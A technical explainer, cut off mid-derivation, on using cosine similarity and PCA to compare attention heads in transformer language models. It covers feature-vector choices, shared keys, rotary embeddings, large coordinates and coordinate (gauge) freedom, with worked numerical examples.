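# Comparing attention heads with cosine similarity and PCA: redundancy, clusters, specialization and what the geometry proves

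## What an attention head computes, and what cosine similarity and PCA measure

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and revises those lists in a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part that processes each token separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel on the same input, each with its own weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with eight heads per layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all.

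Training, not a designer, determines what each of these heads does, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They usually ask which heads duplicate each other, which form groups, and which stand out from the rest. Duplication matters partly because removing it can save memory. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that heads in a layer overlap, and builds an attention layer that stores one shared set of keys and values plus a small correction for each head, in about half the usual memory. Groups would let researchers study a handful of families instead of hundreds of separate heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a visualization tool from Anthropic, reports that outliers, the heads at the extremes of a metric, are often the ones doing something interpretable.

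Cosine similarity and principal component analysis (PCA) are two standard tools for these questions. Both work on vectors, and a head produces several kinds.

### One head, step by step

The input to a head is the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each token. It starts as the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token), and every layer adds its results to it. The vector for the token at position $i$ is written $x_i$, and in GPT-2 small it has 768 numbers, the model width $d$. Models also rescale $x_i$ before each layer uses it (layer normalization). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) leaves this step out of its equations because most of it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, and the formulas here leave it out too.

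The head first multiplies $x_i$ by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

In GPT-2 small, each matrix has 64 rows and 768 columns, so the query, key and value vectors each have 64 numbers. This number is the head width $d_h$, and the 12 heads in a layer have a combined width of 12 × 64 = 768. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of token is relevant to token $i$, the key encodes the properties of token $i$ that other tokens' queries can match, and the value encodes the information that moves from token $i$ to those tokens when they match.

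Next the head scores the query of token $i$ against the key of each token $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The dot product in the numerator is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. If the 64 components of a query and a key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance 64 and standard deviation 8. Dividing by 8 reduces the standard deviation to 1. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because they suspected that large scores would push the softmax that follows into a region where the training signal almost vanishes.

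The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

Suppose the third token of a text has a score of 2 with the first token, 1 with the second and 0 with itself. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table of these weights, with one row for each token, is the head's attention pattern.

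The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, the output weights, which has 768 rows and 64 columns:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

The vector $h_i$ is the head output. It has 768 numbers again, and the model adds it to the residual stream.

Vaswani and colleagues wrote the last step differently, joining the $r_i$ vectors of all heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head and adding up the heads' separate outputs. This equivalence lets us speak of a single head's output. All the outputs are in the coordinates of the residual stream, so an analyst can compare them directly. Queries and keys are harder to compare because applying the same rotation to both inside a head leaves every score unchanged,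 as *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) points out.

Substituting the first formulas into the later ones merges the four weight matrices into two:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK matrix, and $W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix. Both are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small, but their rank is at most 64 because each head has only 64 dimensions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) describes the QK matrix as capturing where information comes from and the OV matrix as capturing what information moves. Two heads can agree on one and differ on the other. For instance, both might attend to the previous token, while one copies its spelling and the other copies its grammatical role. A claim that two heads are similar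 therefore has to specify which vectors or matrices were compared.

### Masking, rotary embeddings and shared keys

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so no token may draw on later ones. Models enforce this with a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, making their weights exactly zero. This is why the sums above stop at $i$. The first token therefore gives itself a weight of 1 in every head, so the mask makes attention patterns alike in this respect regardless of what the heads learned.

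The score formula contains no term for position. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed rotary position embeddings, which split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) lists this as the most common scheme today. Under the default setting, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024, *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*). Values are not rotated, but anyone comparing queries or keys has to specify whether the vectors come from before or after the rotation.

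In the original design, every head has its own keys and values, and a model generating text must reload all of them at every step. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) reduced the amount of data to reload with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Using a single group for the whole layer gives the older multi-query attention, and using one group per head gives the original design. *HydraHead* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as the predominant choice in modern large language models. Heads in the same group have identical keys by construction, so the perfect similarity of those keys is not evidence that the heads learned the same thing.

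### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Take $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$. Both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Stretching $b$ to $(40, 30)$ multiplies both the dot product and the length of $b$ by ten, so the cosine stays at 0.96.

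Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but length in an attention head affects both its attention weights and its output. If we double the length of the query in the earlier example, where a token had scores of 2, 1 and 0, the new query has a cosine of exactly 1 with the old one, but the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the weight on the first token rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Similarly, if one head adds a vector of length 10 to the residual stream and another adds a vector of length 0.1 in the same direction, their outputs have a cosine of 1, but the first shifts the stream a hundred times as far.

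The meaning of a given cosine also depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine between two independent random directions in $n$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.125 for 64 dimensions and about 0.036 for 768. In GPT-2 small, a cosine of 0.3 is therefore 2.4 standard deviations above the mean for two queries, and more than 8 for two head outputs. Real activations are not random directions, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but it shows why the same threshold doesn't suit every kind of vector.

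Cosine similarity can also compare matrices if each is first flattened into a vector. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares whole attention patterns this way, prompt by prompt. The method has a weakness when applied to weight matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out, for the OV matrix, that the raw cosine does not account for how much of the model's activity lies in the directions the matrix reads. Two heads can therefore score as similar because they agree on inputs that rarely occur.

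### Principal component analysis

Cosine similarity takes two vectors at a time. PCA takes a whole set and looks for the directions along which the set is most spread out. It begins by subtracting the mean from every point. The first principal component is the direction in which the centred points have the largest variance, the second is the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If the $n$ centred points are the rows of a matrix $X$, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

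$$C = \frac{1}{n} X^\top X$$

and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

Four points in the plane illustrate PCA: (5, 7), (1, 3), (3.5, 4.5) and (2.5, 5.5). Their mean is (3, 5), and subtracting it gives (2, 2), (−2, −2), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The covariance matrix has 2.125 on the diagonal and 1.875 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2.125 + 1.875 = 4 and 2.125 − 1.875 = 0.25. The first component lies along the direction (1, 1) and accounts for 4/4.25, or 94%, of the variance.

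Along the first component, which keeps 94% of the variance, the four points sit at 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0. The third and fourth points have the same position because they differ only along the falling diagonal, which the summary leaves out. PCA plots of heads can hide differences in the same way, since they usually show two or three components out of 64 or more.

Variance is also a poor guide to importance, because a direction with little variance can still affect the attention scores. Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses, not as a test. They note that behaviours might separate along high-variance directions that don't affect the attention score, or only in more dimensions than the plot shows.

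PCA is also sensitive to vector length, which cosine similarity ignores. A point ten times as far from the mean as the others contributes a hundred times as much to the variance, so a few long vectors can determine the first component by themselves. Some analysts scale every vector to length 1 before running PCA. This stops the long vectors from dominating, but it discards the information in their lengths, as cosine similarity does.

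### One point per head, or one point per token

Papers on attention heads print two kinds of scatter plot that are easy to mistake for each other.

In one kind of plot, each point is a head, so GPT-2 small gives 144 points, or 12 for a single layer. The analyst must first reduce each head to one vector, called a head feature vector, and the choice of vector affects the result. O'Neill and colleagues run PCA over heads, starting from a table of similarities between every pair, to estimate how much diversity their more efficient attention layer preserves. The opening view of HeadVis also plots one point per head, but lets the user pick any two measured quantities as axes instead of PCA components.

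In the other kind of plot, each point represents a token as a single head processes it. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one head of GPT-2 small produces 1,000 queries, each a point in 64 dimensions. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots the query and key vectors of words together in this way. HeadVis has a variant for each head in which a point represents a pair of tokens, the one attending and the one it attends to.

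The meaning of a cluster in a PCA plot depends on whether each point is a head or a token within one head. Two clusters of heads may mean that the model has two families of heads. Two clusters of tokens may mean that the head treats two kinds of token differently, but they don't show whether other heads resemble it. Likewise, an isolated point is an unusual head in a plot of heads and an unusual token in a plot of tokens. Papers often label both plots as a PCA of attention heads, so it helps to check what a point represents before interpreting its position.

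*Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* describes a pipeline that computes features of each head's attention patterns on many prompts and runs PCA on those features, so that each head becomes a cloud of points. The pipeline then uses the distances between clouds to place each head as a single point on a map.

### Position and function

Cosine similarity and PCA describe where vectors lie, but they don't establish what a head does for the model. A head's function is its effect on the model's predictions, which depends on how later layers use its output. Those layers read the residual stream through their own weights, so they may ignore the large component that two head outputs share and respond to a small one in which the outputs differ. They also receive only the sum of what the heads in a layer add, and *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* argues from a controlled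 setting that a task can constrain this sum without fixing how the heads divide it. Two heads with nearly parallel outputs can therefore both be necessary if the model depends on the size of their sum, and two heads with outputs at right angles can do the same job if a later layer responds to both directions alike. To find out what a head does, a researcher has to intervene in the model, for example by ablation, which means removing or replacing the head's output and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

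## Building a feature vector for each head

Building a feature vector for a head means choosing what to record, which text and token positions to record it from, how to combine the values across tokens, what to subtract, and how to scale the result.

### What to record

Attention patterns are the easiest to compare because the same entry in every head's pattern is the weight that one particular token gives to another. An analyst can flatten two patterns and compare them entry by entry, even when the heads come from separately trained models, which is why *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* uses them. However, a pattern leaves out the value vectors, so it can't show what a head copies. Attention weights are also never negative, so the cosine of two patterns can't fall below 0 and is usually well above 0 even for unrelated heads.

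A comparison of whole patterns can also miss the few entries that matter most. In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) studied a design in which each head computes two attention patterns and subtracts one from the other. The two patterns were very similar overall, but much less similar on the 5% of tokens that received the most attention.

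Head outputs share the coordinates of the residual stream and depend on both where a head attends and what it moves. Two heads can write the same vector after attending to different tokens, so the outputs don't show how a head produced them. Queries, keys and values show the intermediate steps, but their coordinates differ from head to head.

Building the vector from a head's weights requires no text, so the result can't depend on an unlucky sample, but the analyst has to decide how much each direction in the weights should count. The Composition Score, an older measure, multiplies the matrices of two heads and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that this score gives extra weight to the directions that the matrices stretch most, and they found that routine preprocessing of the weights changes it substantially.

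Recording two features of each head gives some protection against the weaknesses of either one. Kong and colleagues measured the cosine distance between heads' attention patterns and the centred kernel alignment (CKA, a similarity that ignores rotation and overall scale) between the vectors that the heads compute from their values. Both measures showed less redundancy in the subtracting design than in a standard transformer.

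### Repeated keys and values

In models with grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, and copies of that set can be mistaken for redundant heads. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key and value heads, so four query heads share each set (*QK-Wanda*, 2026). Software can copy the stored keys and values along the head axis to match the number of query heads (*Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, 2026). An analyst who records keys after this step gets 32 key vectors per token in each layer, but only 8 distinct ones.

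The 32 heads form 496 pairs, of which 48 lie within a group and have a cosine of exactly 1. If the average cosine between heads in different groups is 0.1, these copies raise the layer's average to 0.19. The distortion increases with group size. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for text and images, 28 query heads share 4 sets of keys and values, according to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), so 84 of the 378 pairs, or 22%, are false duplicates.

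PCA with one point per head doesn't reveal the problem. Copying every point the same number of times leaves the mean and covariance unchanged, so the components stay the same, and the copies sit exactly on top of each other in the plot. But a clustering algorithm will return eight perfect clusters of four heads.

The remedy is to count each shared key or value head once. Each query head still has its own queries, attention pattern and output, but heads in a group build their outputs from the same values, so some of the similarity between those outputs may also come from the design. Weights can contain copies too, so they need the same check. For example, *HydraHead* replaces some of a trained model's heads with a more efficient kind of attention and initializes the replacements by repeating the old key and value weights.

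### Which text and which tokens

Every head must process the same text, and that text should contain the patterns the heads respond to. Novels contain few brackets, so in a sample of novels, a head that matches closing brackets to opening ones might resemble other heads whose patterns are also rare there. Ordinary, varied text reduces this risk. Prompts written for a single task make a known behaviour easier to isolate, but the similarities they produce may not hold on other text.

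The length of the text also matters. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* matched heads across models that differed only in their random starting weights, and repeated the comparison with prompts of 5 to 50 tokens. Similarity fell sharply as the prompts grew longer. The paper attributes this to more variable interactions between tokens. The causal mask probably contributes, because it makes the first row of every attention pattern the same. That row is one of five in the shortest prompts and one of fifty in the longest.

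From layer 2 to layer 11 of GPT-2, the first token of a text also has nearly the same vector whatever the word is. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that first tokens from different texts had an average cosine above 0.99 in these layers, while tokens in other positions averaged 0.623. A sample made of many short texts therefore contains many near-copies of one vector.

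Many heads also give most of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Suppose two heads both give it a weight of 0.9, and each gives the remaining 0.1 to a different token. The cosine of these two rows is 0.81/0.82 = 0.988, but it falls to 0 if we leave out the first token.

Leaving out the first token can also distort the comparison. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, a head that had 99% of its attention on the first token gets its last 1% multiplied by a hundred, and the comparison then rests on weights that hardly affected the output. Without rescaling, the head's entries all stay close to zero, but cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the same problem occurs. It is safest to report results both with and without the first token.

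### Averaging the tokens or keeping them in order

After these steps, each head has one vector per token. Mean pooling averages them into a single short vector. The alternative is to join the vectors end to end, with the tokens in the same order for every head.

Consider a text of four tokens in which nouns and verbs alternate, and two heads that write along the same direction in the residual stream. Head A writes with strength 3 on nouns and 1 on verbs, and head B does the reverse:

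| | Noun | Verb | Noun | Verb | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Head B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If two heads have the ordered vectors (3, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 1, 3), mean pooling reduces both to 2, so they look identical. The full vectors have a dot product of 12 and a squared length of 20 each, so their cosine is 0.6. Subtracting each head's mean gives (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), whose cosine is −1. The heads' responses to the input move in opposite directions around their means, and mean pooling discards this pattern.

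In general, if $z_{a,t}$ is the vector of head $a$ at token $t$, the cosine of two ordered feature vectors is

$$\cos(f_a, f_b) = \frac{\sum_t z_{a,t} \cdot z_{b,t}}{\sqrt{\sum_t \|z_{a,t}\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \|z_{b,t}\|^2}}$$

Each term in the numerator compares the two heads on the same token, so the result is high only if they respond alike to the same inputs. For head outputs in GPT-2 small, 1,000 tokens give a vector of 768,000 numbers per head, but cosine similarity and PCA over heads need only the dot products between heads, which fit in a 144 by 144 table.

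Tokens with long vectors contribute the most to this sum, so a few of them can determine the result. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* partly avoids this problem by computing a cosine for each prompt and then averaging, which keeps any single prompt from dominating the average.

Mean pooling is reasonable when the average is what you want to study. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, used mean queries and mean keys to work out how a head's scores depend on the distance between tokens. For one head of Phi-1, a small language model, the averages correctly recovered a focus on the nearest tokens but not the head's attention sinks. In the pair of coordinates with the largest mean, only two of more than 800 keys had a positive dot product with the queries. Those two tokens received a large share of the attention, but their keys barely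 affected the average.

Averaging over 1,000 tokens also shrinks independent variation by a factor of about 32 but leaves the constant part unchanged. Mean-pooled vectors therefore consist largely of each head's fixed offset, which may have little to do with how the head treats different inputs.

### Before or after the rotary embedding

For queries and keys, the effect of rotary position embeddings depends on how the analyst combines the tokens. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) gives the relevant formula. If $M_m$ is the rotation at position $m$, then

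$$(M_m q_m) \cdot (M_n k_n) = q_m^\top M_{n-m}\, k_n$$

The same algebra applies to the queries of two heads at the same token. Their positions differ by 0, so the rotation cancels. If both heads use the same angles, their ordered feature vectors have the same cosine before and after rotation.

Mean pooling gives different results before and after rotary position embeddings rotate the queries and keys. If a head's query is the same at every token, its rotated copies point in all directions in the fastest pair of coordinates, which turns by 1 radian per token. Their average over 1,000 tokens keeps at most 0.2% of the original length in that pair. The slowest pair turns by only about a tenth of a radian over the whole text, so its average keeps more than 99.9%. Averaging after rotation therefore removes nearly everything in the fast pairs. Averaging before rotation keeps all pairs but leaves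 out the positional effects that help determine the head's attention scores. Jonasson takes statistics before rotation.

*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant difference between recording queries and keys before rotation and recording them after. The finding concerns the size of each coordinate over a whole text, which should change little because a rotation preserves the length of every pair of coordinates. Averages taken before and after rotation could still differ.

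### Shared means and very large coordinates

Suppose two vectors have 64 coordinates. One coordinate is 50 in both, and the other 63 are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The shared coordinate contributes 50² = 2,500 to the dot product, and the others contribute about 0. The squared length of each vector is about 2,500 + 63, so

$$\cos \approx \frac{2500}{2500 + 63} \approx 0.975$$

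The two vectors are unrelated in 63 of their 64 coordinates, yet their cosine similarity is close to 1 because of the shared coordinate. Without that coordinate, the cosine is about 0, give or take 0.13.

PCA subtracts the mean, so a coordinate that is exactly 50 everywhere becomes 0. But large coordinates often vary too. If this one has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, its variance is 100, against 63 for all the others combined, and the first principal component will mostly follow this coordinate and account for about 61% of the variance. The coordinate also dominates cosine similarity after the mean is subtracted. Two vectors with 60 in this coordinate have a cosine of about 0.61, and a vector with 60 and one with 40 have a cosine of about −0.61.

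Researchers first documented this problem in the word vectors that whole layers produce. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions, as the average cosine between randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, this average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

Timkey and van Schijndel then traced the effect to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine. In the last layer of XLNet, another language model, one coordinate had a mean of 180 while the rest averaged close to 0. After they removed that coordinate, the new cosines explained less than 3% of the variance in the old ones, so the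 list of similar pairs was almost entirely different.

More recent work finds large coordinates inside individual heads. Jin and colleagues measured the size of every query and key coordinate over a text and called a coordinate massive if it exceeded five times the head's average. Massive coordinates appeared in all nine groups of models they list that use rotary embeddings, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and in none of the four that don't, including GPT-2. They occurred in queries and keys but not in values. They sit at similar positions in different heads, so one or two of them can make the cosine between two heads strongly positive or negative. Jonasson also found large values at particular rotary frequencies across heads, layers and models.

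Queries and keys can also have strong shared means. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, calculated the cosine between the mean query and the mean key in three models with 8 billion parameters, after excluding the first key:

| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.15 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
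| Ministral 3 8B | −0.72 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.66 |

In Llama and Ministral, the average query and the average key point in strongly opposed directions, so the first component of a PCA on queries and keys together can end up separating the two types of vector. This opposition is almost absent in Qwen3, so an analyst can't assume the effect is the same size in every model.

*ECOKV* (2026) presents a method for discarding stored keys and values to save memory. It concludes that a high cosine between keys does not necessarily mean they are redundant, so it combines cosine similarity with the average distance between a head's keys, which measures how spread out they are.

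Large coordinates matter to the model in some cases but not in others. Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero and found that those dominating the cosine in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had very little influence on the predictions. Jin and colleagues found the opposite for queries and keys. Replacing the massive values in Llama 3 8B with an average cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76.9% to 4.0%, while replacing small values left it at 77.4%. Accuracy on simple questions about cities fell less when the massive values were replaced, from 99.4% to 88.2%. Removing a large coordinate before comparing heads can therefore be a sensible way to examine the other coordinates, but it may also remove something the heads use.

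### Centring

Centring can mean subtracting a head's own average over tokens or subtracting the average over heads at each token. The first keeps only how a head's response varies with the input, as in the noun and verb example. It discards any constant vector the head adds at every token, which can matter for head outputs. This loss is harmless for keys in a model without rotary embeddings, because adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores equally, and the softmax cancels the shift.

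Subtracting the average over heads removes what they have in common, and PCA with one point per head does this automatically. The subtraction also makes the vectors sum to zero, which lowers their cosines. For $n$ heads whose centred vectors have equal length, the average pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.09 for the 12 heads of one GPT-2 layer and −0.007 for all 144. A slightly negative average after centring is therefore not evidence that the heads learned to differ from one another.

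Ethayarajh's correction was instead to subtract a baseline, the average cosine of random pairs, from each measured similarity. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than an average random pair. Subtracting the same number from every cosine keeps the ranking of pairs, which subtracting a mean vector before computing the cosines can change. For ordered feature vectors, shuffling the tokens of one head gives a similar baseline, because it preserves the head's mean and large coordinates but breaks the match between the two heads' inputs.

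### Scaling

Centring leaves large variances in place, so some analysts also standardize, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the similarities matched human judgments of word similarity. Standardization worked best overall. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most cases but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also varied a lot. Removing the leading principal components usually helped, but the benefit depended heavily on how many they removed. Replacing values with their ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardization. Matching human judgments of word similarity is a poor guide to what makes two heads alike, so these results support checking several corrections rather than relying only on standardization.

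Standardization also amplifies coordinates that hardly vary, giving noise the same weight as signal. Its result depends on the choice of axes, which is acceptable for head outputs because all heads share the same axes, provided that the analyst uses one set of standard deviations for every head. For queries and keys, a rotation inside a head can change the standardized result without changing the model's behaviour.

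Scaling to length 1 can apply to a head's whole ordered vector or to each token's vector separately. Scaling the whole vector removes differences in overall strength between heads but keeps the differences between tokens. Scaling each token's vector separately gives a token on which the head does almost nothing as much influence as one on which it is highly active, so two mostly inactive heads can look similar or different because of negligible outputs.

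### What a published comparison should state

A reader can reproduce and judge a comparison of heads only if the paper records these choices. The entries on the right describe an invented study of GPT-2 small.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | Head outputs, after the output weights, for all 144 heads |
| Shared keys and values | None in this model; otherwise one entry per shared head |
| Text | 200 encyclopedia passages of 128 tokens, the same for every head |
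| Positions | All except the first token; a second analysis with it included |
| Combination | 25,400 tokens in a fixed order, without averaging |
| Rotary embedding | None in this model; otherwise before or after rotation |
| Centring | Each head's own mean over tokens |
| Scaling | Length 1 for each head's whole vector |
| Large coordinates | Share of the average cosine from the top three; results without them |
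| Baseline | Average cosine after shuffling one head's tokens |

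## Why the query and key vectors of different heads have no shared coordinates

Each head has its own coordinates, so the queries of two heads can't be compared directly, even after centring or scaling. The fifth number in one head's queries has no connection with the fifth number in another's, and training could have produced a head with the same behaviour but completely different queries and keys. Values have the same problem, but attention patterns and head outputs don't, and several other measures avoid it wholly or partly.

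### Different queries, same attention

Take any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $M$ and change a head's weights as follows, where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $M$:

$$W_Q \to M W_Q, \qquad W_K \to M^{-\top} W_K$$

Every query $q_i$ becomes $M q_i$ and every key $k_j$ becomes $M^{-\top} k_j$, but their dot product stays the same:

$$(M q_i) \cdot (M^{-\top} k_j) = q_i^\top M^\top M^{-\top} k_j = q_i \cdot k_j$$

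The scores, the attention pattern and the head output therefore don't change either. This is the head's coordinate freedom, which many papers call gauge freedom. Papers that store the weight matrices transposed write the change of coordinates as $W_Q M$ and $W_K M^{-\top}$. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that if a model adds bias vectors to its queries and keys, the same two matrices must multiply those biases.

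Suppose heads have width 2. For some token, head A's query and key are both (1, 0), and head B's are both (0, 1). The dot product of query and key is 1 in each head, but the cosine between the two heads' queries is 0. A quarter turn takes head A's vectors to head B's. If the same turn relates the two heads at every token, their attention patterns are identical, but an analyst who compares their queries will conclude that they have nothing in common.

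$M$ can also stretch vectors, which changes the cosines between queries of a single head. The queries (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every query by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. Dividing the first coordinate of every key by 3 then returns all the scores to their original values.

*Multi-Head Attention*, by Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, made the argument about rotations in 2020 and concluded that comparing the query matrices of different heads can't show whether they attend to the same features. The paper instead examined the products of query and key weights in BERT-base, a language model with 12 heads of width 64 in each layer. Individual heads were not low-rank on average, and neither were the joined query weights or the joined key weights of a whole layer. But in the product of the joined query and key weights, a third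 of the dimensions captured almost all the energy (the sum of the squared singular values). Cordonnier and colleagues took this as evidence that heads learn to use the same subspaces.

The finding is weaker than it looks, because multiplying two matrices tends to concentrate the energy even if they are unrelated. For large square matrices of random numbers, the top third of the dimensions holds about 74% of the energy of one matrix and about 87% for a product of two. The joined product is also the sum of the heads' QK matrices, so heads with opposite QK matrices would cancel out.

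### Values and output weights

The same freedom exists between values and output weights. For any invertible $N$, the change

$$W_V \to N W_V, \qquad W_O \to W_O N^{-1}$$

turns every value $v_j$ into $N v_j$, and the new output weights undo this. The head output is the same as before:

$$W_O N^{-1} \sum_j A_{ij} N v_j = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

In GPT-2 small, $M$ and $N$ each contain 64² = 4,096 numbers that an analyst can choose freely, as long as each matrix is invertible. Across 144 heads, the two matrices contain 1,179,648 numbers, equal to about 1% of the model's parameters. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, count over 1.1 million such redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. They also changed the weights of trained GPT-2 models along these dimensions, and the outputs stayed the same to machine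 precision, but other changes to the weights produced large errors.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem about standard attention layers in which all the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same QK matrix. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and their weights can differ only by the order of the heads and by matrices like $M$ and $N$. The QK and OV matrices don't depend on $M$ or $N$, so they contain everything about the heads that the layer's function determines.

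### Rotary embeddings, shared keys and normalization

Rotary position embeddings put a rotation between the query and the key, and $M$ has to pass through it. If $R(\tau)$ is the rotation for two tokens at distance $\tau$, the scores stay the same only if

$$M^\top R(\tau) M^{-\top} = R(\tau) \quad \text{for every distance } \tau$$

Each pair of coordinates forms a plane that turns at its own speed. If $M$ mixed a fast plane with a slow one, part of the query would turn at the wrong speed and the scores would change. $M$ can therefore only rotate and rescale each plane separately, a result derived in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026). For a head of width 64, this reduces the free numbers in $M$ from 4,096 to 64, one angle and one scale for each of the 32 planes. Values don't rotate, so $N$ can still be any invertible matrix.

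This smaller freedom still changes cosines. In the stretching example above, the cosine goes from 0 to 0.8 if the two coordinates belong to different planes. Within each plane, only the product of the query and key lengths and the angle between the two vectors stay fixed. If the query becomes three times as long, the key becomes a third as long. A large coordinate in the queries alone may therefore reflect how training divided the scale between queries and keys.

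Grouped-query attention also reduces the freedom, because several query heads share the same keys. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that all the query heads in a group must use the same rotation, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) makes the same point about rescaling. So Llama 3.1 8B has 8 separate choices of query and key coordinates per layer instead of 32. Queries are easier to compare within a group than across groups, because two queries in the same group that give the same score with every possible key must be the same vector. But stretching the whole group's coordinates can still change the cosine between two different queries.

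Some models also normalize each query and key before taking the dot product. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the usual formula, which, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\gamma_q \odot q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d_h}\sum_c q_c^2}}$$

Here $\gamma_q$ is a list of learned gains, one per coordinate, which the heads usually share, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Keys have the same formula with their own gains. The denominator depends on the length of the query, which a rotation preserves but a stretch does not. *KroQuant* (2026) tested several kinds of normalization numerically and found that only this one, without the gains, commutes with rotations; adding a learned gain for each coordinate removes that property.

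Normalization removes the effect of the overall scale of $W_Q$ and of $W_K$. If the gains are all equal, it also restricts $M$ to a rotation, or to a rotation within each plane if the model has rotary embeddings. Cosines between the normalized queries of one head then no longer depend on $M$, but each head still has its own rotation. If the gains all differ, $M$ can only change signs. This fixes each head's axes, but the same axis can still represent different features in different heads. Two heads can store the same feature in different coordinates with similar gains, and their queries will then have a cosine near 0 even though their attention is almost the same.

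### A constant added to every key

Keys have a further freedom. Suppose we add the same vector $b$ to every key of a head, after any rotary embedding. The score of token $i$ with token $j$ becomes

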